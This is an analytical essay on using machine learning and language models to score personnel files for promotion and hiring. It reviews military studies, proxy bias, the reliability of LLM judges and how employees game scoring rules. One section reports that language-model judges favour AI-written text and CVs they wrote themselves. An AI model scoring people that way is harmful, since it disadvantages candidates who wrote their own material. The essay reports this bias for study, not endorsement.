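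For *How the U.S. Air Force Can Incorporate New Data Technologies*, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2022) took the records of officers who had gone before promotion boards for lieutenant colonel and colonel. They turned each officer's reports into a "bag of words", a list of the words that appear, without their order, so "the captain rescued the squadron" and "the squadron rescued the captain" produce the same bag.

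The researchers then tried several algorithms, and a support vector machine best predicted the boards' decisions. It treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension for every word, and finds the boundary that best separates the officers who were promoted from those who were not.

By 2024 the project had become the Personnel Records Scoring System, or PReSS. Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, used it to predict the results of the same two promotion boards and also the scores from a board that considers officers for further professional education. The simplest approach has four steps:

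1. Break the text into terms.
2. Record which terms each officer's file contains.
3. Fit a model that predicts past decisions from those terms.
4. Turn the model's output into something a decision-maker can use.

In an invented example of the third step, a linear model starts every officer at −1.0 and has learned three weights: +1.8 for "best in the wing", +0.9 for "ready for command" and −0.7 for "dependable". An officer whose file contains the first two phrases scores −1.0 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which a common formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts into an 85% chance of promotion. An officer whose file contains "ready for command" and "dependable" scores −0.8, or a 31% chance. "Dependable" is a compliment, but it would get a negative weight if raters tended to use it when they had nothing better to say about an officer.

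Because the score is a sum, anyone can see which phrases produced it. Schulker and colleagues proposed using this to write summary reports that highlight the statements that help an officer most and those that hurt. A board member could then go straight to those statements.

The simple linear models predicted board results about as well as deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and can in principle take account of context and word order. The 2024 study attributes this to the constrained language of Air Force reports. Raters have little space and use stock phrases that everyone on a board understands, so context adds little information beyond which phrases appear.

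Noise in the boards' decisions may also limit how accurately any model can predict them, as in the worked example of merit and visibility. If the linear model already captures most of what is systematic in the decisions, a deep learning model can predict them only slightly better.

RAND found that the most influential terms were ones that experienced officers would recognise as signals of good performance, although nobody had specified those terms for the model. This suggests that the model had not simply picked up accidents of formatting or scanning, but it is weaker evidence that the signals are right. Experienced officers wrote the reports and sat on the boards, so a model that had learned how they signal good performance would naturally seem sensible to them. The same applies to the Army leaders who examined AutoCSL's workings and viewed them favourably.

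### What the 2025 version added

*Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extended PReSS from officers to senior enlisted personnel and added structured data from the Air Force's personnel database to the text of the reports. Models could predict career outcomes from either source alone, but the most accurate ones used both. The new version was more accurate on stricter measures and could adapt more easily when the data changed.

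It also showed that some features are associated with promotion throughout a career, while others become more or less important with seniority. This could help airmen learn what boards reward at the next rank, and Hyde and colleagues suggested using the system to give personnel automated feedback.

They recommended using PReSS operationally to support human decisions about majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels and senior enlisted personnel. Earlier RAND work was more cautious about high-stakes uses. The 2021 study said that concerns about privacy, fairness and explanation were greatest where a system would affect officers' careers. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) advised starting with limited cases and expanding gradually. It is unclear whether the promotion-board experiments that the Air Force disclosed in May 2026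 use PReSS.

Hyde and colleagues propose using PReSS as an "objective benchmark" for the decisions of raters and of the teams that manage officers' development. This use deserves more suspicion than the other proposed uses. The benchmark is objective in that it applies the same weights to everybody, but those weights come from earlier human decisions. A team that departs from the benchmark may be making a mistake, or it may have noticed an officer whom earlier boards would have undervalued.

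### What agreement with a board establishes

*Deep Neural Networks*, by Newton and Masaitis, reports unusually full accuracy figures for a smaller Air Force project. Air Force Special Operations Command convenes about 15 colonels and generals to choose candidates for squadron command. Each scores every file from 6 to 10, and the command ranks officers by their average score. Newton and Masaitis trained a neural network to predict that average from 75 items of career data, using the 2020 panel's scores for 332 flying officers.

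Newton and Masaitis tested the network on 83 records they had held back. Its scores differed from the panel's by 0.145 points on average and 0.666 points at most. The panel had selected 43 of the 83 officers. The network picked 38 of them and nobody the panel had rejected, so it matched the panel's decision in 78 cases, or 94%. Selecting every officer would have matched it in 52%. Newton and Masaitis repeated the exercise more than 100 times with similar errors in nearly every run, so the result was not due to a lucky split of the data.

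The network reproduces this panel's scores well. The panel's rules required members to discuss a file only when their scores differed by two points or more, and the network's score was usually much closer than that to the panel's average. This is a sensible reason to use the network to sort files into a first rough order, as Newton and Masaitis proposed.

But the training and test records all came from the same panel in the same year, so the 94% does not measure how well the network would match next year's panel, which might have different members and instructions. It also does not measure how the 43 officers did as commanders, or how the other 40 would have done.

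The same gap affects AutoCSL and PReSS. In the earlier example, the board's ratings correlated at .40 with merit. A program that copied those ratings perfectly, including their noise, would agree with the board 100% of the time, and its ratings would still correlate at .40 with merit. High agreement is useful if an institution already trusts its boards and wants the same decisions faster, but it doesn't show whether that trust is justified.

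In *Cadet Training and Personality Metrics Longitudinally Predict Officer In-Unit Performance*, Legree, Purl and colleagues (2019) compared measures taken during Army officer training with the cadets' later performance in their units, and reported a correlation of .37. This is evidence about people entering the officer corps, not about promotion, and measures of performance in a unit are also flawed. The correlation can't be compared directly with the 94% and 96.4% figures because the scales are different, but unlike them, it concerns how officers later performed.

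Such a check is harder once a screen is in place, because the Army sees only how the invited officers perform in command. As with the wartime pilots, screening narrows the range of scores. RAND's 2022 report warns that a test used to screen recruits can then show little relationship to success, or even a negative one, while still screening effectively.

Some evidence suggests that files leave out things that matter for command. The U.S. Army's assessment programme collects feedback on each candidate from peers and subordinates, chosen at random from people who worked with the officer in the past five years. The Army called one round the largest collection of such feedback in its history, and the general in charge said the feedback helped to identify "counterproductive leaders". AutoCSL's three inputs do not include this feedback.

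Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Can Evaluate Officers Better* reports that the first such programme, in 2020, chose 34% fewer officers for command than the old system, in which a board only read files. The comparison suggests that officers with strong files, which are all AutoCSL can detect, don't always perform well over five days, but it doesn't prove that the new choices were better.

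### Whether leaving out names, race and branch removes their influence

Malejko's team left race, sex and branch out of AutoCSL's training data because, in Malejko's words, "some of those things may correlate with different scores". The Army says its newer screening also ignores names, branches and ranks. But other parts of the record correlate with these attributes. AutoCSL could still disadvantage military intelligence officers, for example, because their branch affected the words in their reports. Leaving branch out may even have made the problem harder to fix, since a model given each officer's branch could have compared intelligence officers with one another.

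Race and sex can affect a model's predictions in a similar way, even when they are excluded from its inputs. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, built a model of promotion to commander in the Navy that used neither. Lockwood, King and Augustine (2020), in *Explaining Differences in Predicted O-5 Promotion Outcomes by Race/Ethnicity and Sex*, warned that other features could act as proxies for them. The strongest predictor of promotion was an officer's subspecialty, an area of specialised knowledge and training. The researchers grouped the subspecialties into 23 categories, and in about half of these, almost all the officers were white men.

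A model that rewards one of those subspecialties therefore favours white men even if it has no information about race or sex. Whether this is unfair depends on why the Navy values the subspecialty and how officers enter it. The study found only correlations and could not establish either. It lists both personal preference and institutional barriers as possible reasons for the separation.

Newton and Masaitis also withheld race and sex from their network, then tested whether its scores differed by group. They found no significant differences in the network's scores or the panel's. But only 13 of the 332 officers were women and only eight were recorded as Hispanic or Latino, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The scores did vary with an officer's aircraft community and route into the service, and Newton and Masaitis noted that neither factor necessarily indicates performance.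 Air Force Academy graduates, for example, scored slightly higher on average than officers from university training programmes.

Human boards offer a more direct test of removing this information. In August 2020 the Army stopped showing boards official photographs and ordered the redaction of data identifying race, ethnicity or gender. *Striving for Diversity* (Lytell, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) reports that from 2001 to early 2022, 90.9% of eligible white officers and 85.8% of eligible Black officers were promoted to major. For colonel, the figures were 63.5% and 53.2%.

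RAND and IDA both studied the effect of the change, and reached different conclusions.

| | RAND: Lytell and colleagues | IDA: Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards* |
|---|---|---|
| Changes studied | Army photographs and other identifiers, 2020 | Army photographs, 2020; Navy photographs, 2005 and 2016; Air Force minority label, 2002 |
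| Army data after the change | Two years | One year |
| Finding on race and ethnicity | Gap with white officers narrowed, mainly in promotion to major | No significant effect after correction for multiple tests |

IDA's estimates for the Army were in the opposite direction from RAND's. After the photographs were removed, the promotion rate of Black officers fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to that of white officers, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The estimated falls for Hispanic and Asian officers were 2.4 and 2.6 points. Eliezer and colleagues did not trust the Hispanic and Asian results, which changed with the statistical model and were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. IDA also had to extrapolate from trends over the previous five years to produce the Army estimates.

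RAND had more data from after the change but called its evidence preliminary, and other influences on promotion could have changed over the same two years. The findings may also conflict less than they appear to, because IDA combined the ranks, while RAND saw the improvement mainly at one rank. IDA's evidence from the Navy and Air Force covers longer periods and also shows no clear benefit for Black officers. Given these studies, a large effect is unlikely, but a modest effect on promotion to major remains possible.

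IDA also tested whether minority officers whose names suggest their ethnicity did worse than those whose names don't, which would be a sign of bias by the boards. They appeared to do worse in some comparisons, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for rank, year, occupational group and social background. IDA lacked the full promotion files, so it could test for signs of bias but couldn't measure its size.

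These results don't show how much bias exists in promotion as a whole. IDA interviewed 131 board members and staff, who tended to say that boards were fair and that disparities arose earlier, in assignments and performance evaluations. Board members have an interest in saying so. But if they are right, hiding names from a board or a model comes too late, because the disparities are already in the evaluations, which are the model's main input.

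Saling reported that in the Army's data, women and minority officers had weaker files than white men, many of whom had served in infantry, armour and prestigious command posts. She did not yet know how much of the gap came from differences in branch and opportunity, and wanted to study it. Her team could see the gap only because it had kept data on race, sex and branch, separate from the model's training data, to check the results.

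## Language models that judge people's work and records

AutoCSL and PReSS took their standards from past decisions by Army and Air Force boards, whereas a general language model gets its standards from training that the institution did not influence.

### How a file becomes a score

The prompt is everything the manager sends to the model in one request. For ranking staff, it usually contains an instruction, a rubric, the employee's file and the answer format, such as a number from 1 to 5. The rubric lists the qualities to assess and may describe what each score means. The model writes its answer one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by how well it fits everything before it. An answer of "4" therefore means that "4" was a likely continuation of the rubric and the file.

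Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, published a rubric of this kind in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. Its six headings are experience with similar tasks, industry experience, skills, length and seniority of experience, job titles, and education. It also includes instructions to reason step by step and not to judge anyone on attributes such as race or gender.

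Even this fairly detailed rubric leaves many decisions to the model. It gives recent experience more weight without specifying how much, and it has no rule for a candidate with excellent skills and the wrong degree. A promotion rubric that asks whether someone "shows leadership" leaves far more to the model. How the model scores leadership depends partly on its training text, which may include management advice, job adverts and news stories about executives. It also depends on later tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model using examples of good answers and judgments about which answers are better. An institution can't look up the resulting standard, so it can only test files and see which ones score well.

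A more specific rubric helps if the file contains the relevant evidence. "Subordinates ran the unit successfully while the officer was away" leaves less to the model's judgment than "develops others". If the file has no evidence on a criterion, the model will usually still produce a score.

### Rating files alone or together

Scoring one file at a time is simple, but it produces many ties. Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as selected if the model's score was at or above the median. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected about 68% of candidates, so at least about 18% must have had exactly the median score. An institution that needs an order-of-merit list would need another way to rank those candidates.

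The alternative is to show the model two files and ask which is better. A program can compare every pair and rank people by how many comparisons they win, but 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. The order of the files can also affect the answer. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models used as judges respond to position and length. A careful user would therefore run each pair twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of comparisons and does not remove the advantage of a longer file.

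In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare single ratings with ratings in groups of three and five. In one test, they asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The prompt gave only each executive's name and company, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about them.

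On an ordinary five-point scale, GPT-5-mini gave about 60% of the executives a 3 ("meets expectations") and almost nobody a 1 or a 2. Supervisors in real firms rate similarly. Rilke and Sliwka then changed the scale so that a 1 meant the worst fifth of executives and a 2 the next fifth. The model put 0.2% of executives in the worst fifth and 3.4% in the next. Rating executives in groups of five raised the share in the worst fifth only to 0.8%, and average ratings went up.

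Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this generosity from text in which people rarely criticise leaders harshly. That is plausible, though they did not test it. The executives are also an unusual sample because the model's training data included text about them, whereas its only information about a staff sergeant would be the file.

In the second test, GPT-5-mini wrote 200-word applications for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five assigned levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them without knowing the level. The applications were for hiring rather than promotion, but the assigned levels provide a rough standard for checking the ratings. On the ordinary scale, the ratings missed the assigned level by about 0.75 points on average when the model rated applications one at a time, and by about 0.51 when it rated them in groups of five. When it rated groups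 of five on the percentile scale, it put roughly 20% of applications in each fifth, as instructed.

Group rating therefore looks worthwhile, but the answer key is biased in the model's favour, because GPT-5-mini both defined what a poor application looks like and was tested on recognising one. Each score also depends on the others in the group, so a middling sergeant may score higher in a batch with four weak ones. An institution can reduce this effect by shuffling the batches and averaging the scores over several rounds.

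### Accuracy and consistency

In Rilke and Sliwka's third test, raters' estimates could be checked against workers' actual results. The test used data from an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out words from 100 hard-to-read images, divided across ten pages. Human raters saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average (42.5% correct) and spread for all workers, and estimated that worker's result across all ten pages.

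A single page is partly luck, so the best estimate lies between the page result and the average. GPT-5-mini's ratings followed this logic closely. They fit the formula

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page),

which gives about 36 for a worker who got three words right out of ten and about 62 for one who got eight. This formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the model's ratings.

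The human raters weighed the page result sensibly on average, but they differed widely from one another. They also gave ratings about 10 points higher when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus. The same information had no effect on the model's ratings. After allowing for luck in the page shown, the model's ratings were about 9 points closer to the truth than the humans' when no bonus was at stake, and nearly 13 points closer when one was.

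This is good evidence that a language model can combine clear numbers without favouritism, though a spreadsheet could do the same once someone had worked out the formula. Promotion files rarely contain a measure as clear as the percentage of images a worker typed correctly, and the same model behaved much more like an ordinary supervisor when it had no such number.

Written work lies between these cases. *From Text to Insight* (2026), which began as a 2024 preprint by Li and colleagues, compared human and AI ratings of 744 pieces of text produced as work tasks with the consensus of outside experts. Advanced models' ratings correlated with that consensus at up to .62, compared with .50 for the pooled ratings of the ordinary human raters. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3.

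The .62 is the top of a range across several models, so an institution that picks one model in advance may get a lower figure. The result also concerns single pieces of writing, and much of a manager's work over a year produces no document. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models can only flatter. The newer models were also largely free of the halo effect, in which one good impression raises every other rating. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to it, so findings from 2023 and 2024 may make current models look worse than they are.

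Anzenberg and colleagues tested nine general models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. A candidate counted as successful if the employer invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. When one successful and one unsuccessful candidate were picked at random, the general models scored the successful one higher 74% to 77% of the time. Eightfold's own product, trained on hiring data, did so 85% of the time.

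Eightfold had an obvious interest in that result, and its product had the advantage of being trained on the kind of decision it was tested on predicting. That advantage would be larger if recruiters saw its scores when they made those decisions. The figures show that general models match employers' choices fairly well without having been given any of them, but they don't measure how well anyone did the job.

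When the campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts (*Humanless Resources?*, 2026). One possible cause is that language models normally choose among likely next words partly at random. Researchers can turn this randomness off, as Guey and colleagues did, but a manager typing into a chatbot usually can't. Changing a phrase in the prompt can also change the answer, even with the randomness off.

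### Bronkhorst and Becker's AI assessor

A model built for one assessment avoids some of these problems, because its developers choose and publish the qualities it scores. The most substantial example is in Bronkhorst and Becker's *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026). Pieter Bronkhorst works at both the University of the Western Cape and Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm, so he also has a commercial interest in the results.

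*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes an algorithm built using material from 15,411 people who applied for leadership roles at 283 companies in 38 countries between 2012 and 2021. Each applicant had taken an online assessment centre, writing about 2,200 words in response to some 20 simulated business problems, for a total of about 33 million words.

The researchers first used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to identify 38 themes. Psychologists read the themes and named each as a competency, such as "strategic thinking" or "understanding emotions". Experts then labelled examples of each competency in the applicants' answers, and the model learned to find similar passages in new answers. About 92% of the passages it flagged were correctly flagged, and it found about 91% of those it should have flagged.

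The 38 themes are what applicants tend to write about when they want a leadership job. Some of them surely matter for leading people, but a quality that applicants rarely mention could not become a theme, however much it matters, and the accuracy figures can't show this weakness.

In the main test, the model and three experienced human assessors scored 1,168 new applicants from 52 organisations. The model's overall scores correlated at .63 with the assessors', meaning they shared about 40% of their variation. Across the study's three samples, the correlations ranged from .63 to .73. These figures compare well with the average of .52 between two supervisors rating the same employee, although assessors reading the same answers should agree more than supervisors who see different parts of a job. The model also spread its scores more widely than the humans did, which the paper presents as an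 advantage, but a wider spread is useful only if it reflects real differences between applicants.

A further check of 80 leaders at an international manufacturing company compared scores with human ratings and a career outcome. The paper's abstract reports criterion validities of .51 to .54 but does not define the criterion. Dolan describes it as "career progression". If that is right, the figures show how closely scores track advancement and are not evidence that they track performance.

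Klimoski and Strickland's objection that assessment centres may only predict whom companies like to promote then applies to the model too. The sample is also only 80 people, so an observed correlation of .51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .33 to .66. The study is good evidence that software can stand in for one human assessor on a written exercise, but it adds little to what the .63 already implies about whether the software picks better leaders.

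### The case for a single reader

Human boards divide thousands of files among tired people with different tastes. A language model can apply the same rubric to everyone, without favoring a candidate who once worked for a friend. In the typing experiment, a bonus made human raters noticeably kinder but didn't affect the model's ratings. Supervisors feel similar pressure when a rating affects somebody's career.

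A model can also read every file in full for very little money. Anzenberg and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o at about $10.50 per 1,000 CVs, or roughly a cent each. Promotion files are longer, but even at 50 times the price per file, a board with 5,000 candidates would pay about $2,600. A general model could also read the feedback from peers and subordinates that AutoCSL leaves out.

The best argument for having a language model score people against a rubric is that the institution can add a quality that earlier boards ignored. If the Army decided that training lieutenants should count for a third of the score, it could write that down and rescore everyone the same night. People could then read the rule and argue about it. This is an advantage over both AutoCSL and a senior rater's private preferences, even if the model follows the rubric imperfectly.

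Using a single model also means that any bias it has toward irrelevant features affects every candidate in the same direction, whereas board members' individual quirks partly cancel out.

### Sex, age and race

Researchers have looked for such preferences mostly in hiring, and they disagree about which groups the models favor. Anzenberg and colleagues removed names and other personal details from CVs, then compared how often each model selected people from different groups. The table gives the results for Eightfold's product and two of the nine general models.

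| Share selected (%), Anzenberg and colleagues | Eightfold's model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.2 | 68.4 | 51.8 |
| Men | 59.9 | 68.2 | 55.8 |
| Asian | 64.3 | 76.6 | 66.2 |
| Black | 66.3 | 65.9 | 53.7 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66.9 | 71.7 | 46.7 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9 | 59.3 | 46.2 |
| White | 66.4 | 68.5 | 56.9 |

GPT-4o treated women and men almost identically, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick favoured men by four points and Eightfold's model favoured women by about as much. Both general models selected Asian candidates most often, but GPT-4o selected Hispanic candidates more often than white ones, while Llama 4 Maverick selected them much less often.

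American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Only one of the nine general models, DeepSeek R1, met this threshold across racial groups, with a ratio of 0.81. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest ratio, 0.64. All nine models failed when the researchers compared combinations of race and sex.

These gaps don't prove that the models treated candidates differently because of race. Candidates from different groups may have had different experience or applied for different jobs, and the test did not match them on either. Eightfold's model had smaller gaps and was more accurate on the same candidates, which suggests that gaps this large were avoidable, though the company was again evaluating its own model.

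A matched test compares responses to CVs that differ only in the candidate's apparent race or sex. In a 2004 field experiment, employers gave 50% more callbacks to CVs with white-sounding names than to identical ones with African American names. Anzenberg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gaebler and colleagues that ran a matched test on GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and found no significant differences in scores by race or gender.

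Guey and colleagues used pairs of mirrored statements rather than CVs. They asked ten models how far they agreed with each statement, such as one favouring female managers and the same statement favouring male ones. The tests covered 12 languages and six workplace topics and produced 43,200 responses. All ten models leaned towards female managers and older workers. They also leaned towards the view that candidates with an employment gap are equally capable.

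The scoring makes this lean easy to overstate. "Strongly agree" counts as 2 and "strongly disagree" as −2, with the sign reversed for the mirrored statement. If a model answers "disagree" to the statement favouring women (−1) and "strongly disagree" to the one favouring men (+2 after reversal), its average is +0.5. That looks like a preference for women, even though the model rejected both statements. Guey and colleagues found that models rejected the disfavoured statement more strongly than they endorsed its opposite.

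The three designs measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that doesn't endorse a stereotype in the abstract may still give lower scores to CVs with schools, employers or phrases more common in one group. Promotion files contain many such clues to group membership; the Navy's subspecialties were one example. On this evidence, an institution can't assume that its model favours a particular group or that it favours none. Results for one model don't carry over to another, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

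### The preference for AI-written text

The evidence on writing is more consistent. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) cites a finding by Laurito and colleagues (2025) that language models acting as judges tend to favour AI-generated content. Xu, Li and Jiang have studied a narrower form of this bias in hiring, called self-preference, in which a model favours CVs it wrote. Privacy International's test, which covered only two platforms, also found that generic AI-written CVs scored above human-written ones. Merit is an unlikely explanation, because the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information.

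Even a small scoring bonus for AI-written text matters when few people are promoted. In an invented example, half the candidates use AI to write their self-reviews, and they are no better or worse than the rest. The model's scores follow a bell curve, and AI-written text adds a fifth of a standard deviation. If the institution promotes the top 10%, about 11.7% of those who used AI will get through, compared with 8.3% of those who didn't. A bonus too small to notice in any one file has made them about 40% more likely to be promoted. Employees who hear of such a bonus have good reason to change how they write.

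Models may favor AI as a subject as well as AI-written prose. Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models to estimate salaries for 495 matched pairs of jobs, swapping the titles between the two jobs in each pair. An AI-related title raised the estimate by about 10% with everything else unchanged, whereas the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was about 3%. Salary estimates are not promotion scores, but job titles appear in every personnel file, so an employer would be wise to check whether a model rates an "AI integration lead" above a "systems lead" for the same work.

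### When AI drafts the whole file

In a company that uses AI throughout its promotion reviews, an employee gives a chatbot notes and receives a polished self-review. The manager pastes that into another chatbot and asks for an evaluation. Before the promotion meeting, someone in personnel has a model condense both documents into a paragraph. About a third of managers in the Headway survey had already used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, so at least the manager's step is common.

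Using language models to write evaluations has one benefit. How officers and employees are rated has always depended partly on how well their bosses write, as the Army's developers found. If every manager uses the same competent model, differences in their writing skill matter less. The advantage of AI-written text also shrinks once everybody uses it, unless some people use the model that does the scoring and others use a different one.

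The drafts also lose information. A manager's blunt comment, "she is the only person here I would trust with the merger", may become a sentence about strong leadership in complex situations, which would fit many of her colleagues. If the drafting model assesses employees as generously as GPT-5-mini assessed chief executives, weak performers will also read better than they should. The ranking model then has to compare files after the drafting model has removed many of the differences between them, and it may rely on length, job titles or style instead.

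Repetition can also make a false claim look confirmed. Suppose that the employee's notes take credit for a project that a colleague mostly did. The claim passes into the self-review, then into the manager's evaluation, and appears in the summary as something both sources agree on. A board would normally treat such agreement as some confirmation, but here both sources rely on the employee's notes. The board could discover this only if somebody had kept the notes, the prompts and the manager's own changes.

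## How employees change their behaviour when AI scores them

An employee who uses a chatbot to polish a self-review changes only their personnel file. Scoring can also change the work itself, because employees who know what counts towards promotion have a reason to spend more time on it. Economists studied this effect in schools, factories and sales forces long before AI scoring, and some of their results cast doubt on the idea that better measurement will fix promotion.

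### Why scoring one task takes time from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why most employees earned a fixed wage when standard theory implied that employers should tie pay closely to results. They argued that most jobs combine several tasks, some much easier to measure than others, so a reward for one task also changes how people divide their attention. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may teach the tested basics and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

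Take a captain who divides her week between her own output, which a ranking system scores, and training lieutenants, which it doesn't. In the model, she will willingly work some number of hours without reward, say 40, and doesn't mind how she splits them. If nothing is scored, her commander can ask for 20 hours on each task and get them. Suppose each task is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so every extra hour adds a little less than the one before.

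Once the employee's promotion depends on output, an hour of training takes her as much effort as an hour spent on output but doesn't help her get promoted. She moves all her time to output and works five more hours.

| | Nothing scored | Output scored |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on own output | 20 | 45 |
| Hours training lieutenants | 20 | 0 |
| Value of output | 44.7 | 67.1 |
| Value of training | 44.7 | 0 |
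| Total value to the unit | 89.4 | 67.1 |

The ranking system records a 50% rise in output, while the captain's total contribution falls by 25%.

Few real captains would stop training altogether, since many enjoy it or feel responsible for their lieutenants. The complete switch comes from the assumption that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete less directly. If the institution can measure output without error, the best reward for each extra unit of effort on it is

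*B*₁ − *kB*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of that extra effort, *B*₂ is the value of extra effort on training, and *k* is how much training the captain gives up for each extra unit of effort on output. With *B*₁ = 10, *B*₂ = 8 and *k* = 0.5, the best reward is 6. If *k* rises to 1.25, it is zero, even though the measure of output is perfect. But *k* can also be negative, as with a surgeon who teaches while operating, and then the institution should reward output more than its own value would justify.

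This matters for AI because software tends to improve measurement of what was already easy to count, such as calls handled or code written. In the example with *k* = 0.5, counting output more precisely justifies a larger reward for it, but only up to 6 as long as training goes unmeasured. With *k* = 1.25, even a perfect count justifies no reward. A system that gathered good evidence from the lieutenants could justify more weight on both output and training.

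Another remedy is to separate the tasks, giving one person the measurable work with strong incentives and another person the rest with a fixed wage. An army could appoint full-time trainers, for example, but it would then have to decide how to rank them for promotion against people who have output scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month to a year, so it fits promotion less well. But they warned against rewarding individual projects when people also do team work in which individual contributions are hard to tell apart, and thought piece rates might be "especially dysfunctional in large hierarchies" for this reason.

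### Improving, gaming and leaving

Machine learning assumes that new cases will resemble the training data, but people who know how a model scores them can break that assumption. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a scoring rule. Contestant learns about the rule and may alter their own record, at a cost, before Jury scores it. Jury wants to classify Contestant by the original record, so it has to plan for the alterations.

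Suppose Jury wants to promote everyone whose true score is at least 70. Promotion is worth 10 units of effort to each candidate, and each point of cosmetic improvement takes 2 units. Anyone with a true score of 65 or above can reach 70 without putting in more effort than the promotion is worth. Jury can respond by raising the cutoff to 75, which only candidates with a true score of at least 70 can reach within that limit. This promotes the right people, but a candidate with a true score of 70 has to put in 10 units of effort, as much as the promotion is worth.

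The fix fails if some candidates need more effort than others to raise their scores. A candidate at 65 who needs 1 unit of effort per point, perhaps because a friend sat on last year's board, will reach 75, while a candidate at 72 who needs 4 units per point won't.

In this game Jury cares only about the original record, so it has no reason to welcome any change. But at work, some changes make people better at their jobs. An employee facing a new score can improve, make a cosmetic change or leave, and each option is worthwhile under different conditions.

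Real improvement is worthwhile for employees when it raises the score with about as little effort as cosmetic change does, or when they expect to need the skill later. An officer who will soon command a battalion has a reason to learn how, whatever the score rewards. Cosmetic change is worthwhile when it takes little effort and is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose faking a point takes 1 unit of effort and earning one takes 3. If the institution checks a fifth of the claims and imposes a penalty equivalent to 15 units for each faked point it finds, the average penalty is 3 units per faked point. Faking then takes a total of 4 units, more than the 3 needed for real improvement.

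Employees benefit from leaving when the advantage of promotion over a job elsewhere doesn't justify what they must do to reach the required score. Their departure can help the institution if they are poor performers, but it harms the institution if they are good at something that the score omits and another employer values.

### Guessing what the AI wants

Most employees have to guess the rule by which AI scores them. The best evidence on their guesses comes from *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025). Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believed AI was assessing them. The studies concern job applications, college admissions and entry to a research pool, not promotion.

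The table shows the main comparisons between AI and human assessment. Effects are in standard deviations, except the last, which is a correlation-type measure equivalent to roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

| Setting | Participants | Shift towards analytical |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a job on the platform Upwork | 278 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 0.30 |
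| Self-description, with a third group not assessed | 1,138 | 0.26 |
| Ranking one's own attributes for a place in a real research pool | 1,789 | *r* = 0.11 |

The Upwork study is the closest to ordinary life, but its evidence is the weakest because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. The shifts were modest in all the studies, but they appeared even though nobody had told participants which qualities the AI would score highly. In the college study, participants rated the AI's emphasis on analytical qualities at 5.79 on a seven-point scale and the human assessor's at 4.19. Their belief that the AI put more weight on these qualities accounted for part of the change in how they described themselves.

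Goergen and colleagues then challenged the belief. When they asked participants to consider that the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the difference from human assessment disappeared. When told that algorithms might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition, participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they did under a human assessor. A paragraph of instructions changed what people claimed about themselves, so such claims are an unreliable basis for a score.

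The study with an unassessed group helps to show which self-description was closer to the truth. On a seven-point scale, people rated their analytical approach at 5.42 on average with no assessment, 5.60 under a human assessor and 5.85 under AI, so they exaggerated for both but more for the AI. With a pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. Some of them would probably have passed on a second attempt anyway, because people's answers to the same questions vary over a few days. If the number of promotions were fixed, the pass mark would also rise as everyone's ratings rose.

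The last study is the most relevant to institutions that keep a human in charge, because it found that human involvement reduced the effect of AI assessment but did not remove it. More than 2,300 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26, and a lower total means that people described themselves as more analytical. The median total was 18 when AI assessed them, 20 when a human did, and 19 when AI handled the early stages and a human made the final decision.

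Employees can't change how they present themselves as freely as applicants can, because their bosses know them. But they have years to adjust, and they can change how they work as well as what they write. Goergen and colleagues noticed in an exploratory analysis that people under AI assessment also played down creativity, risk-taking, and ethical and social considerations. If employees did the same in their jobs, the institution could lose some of the behaviour it wants in senior people.

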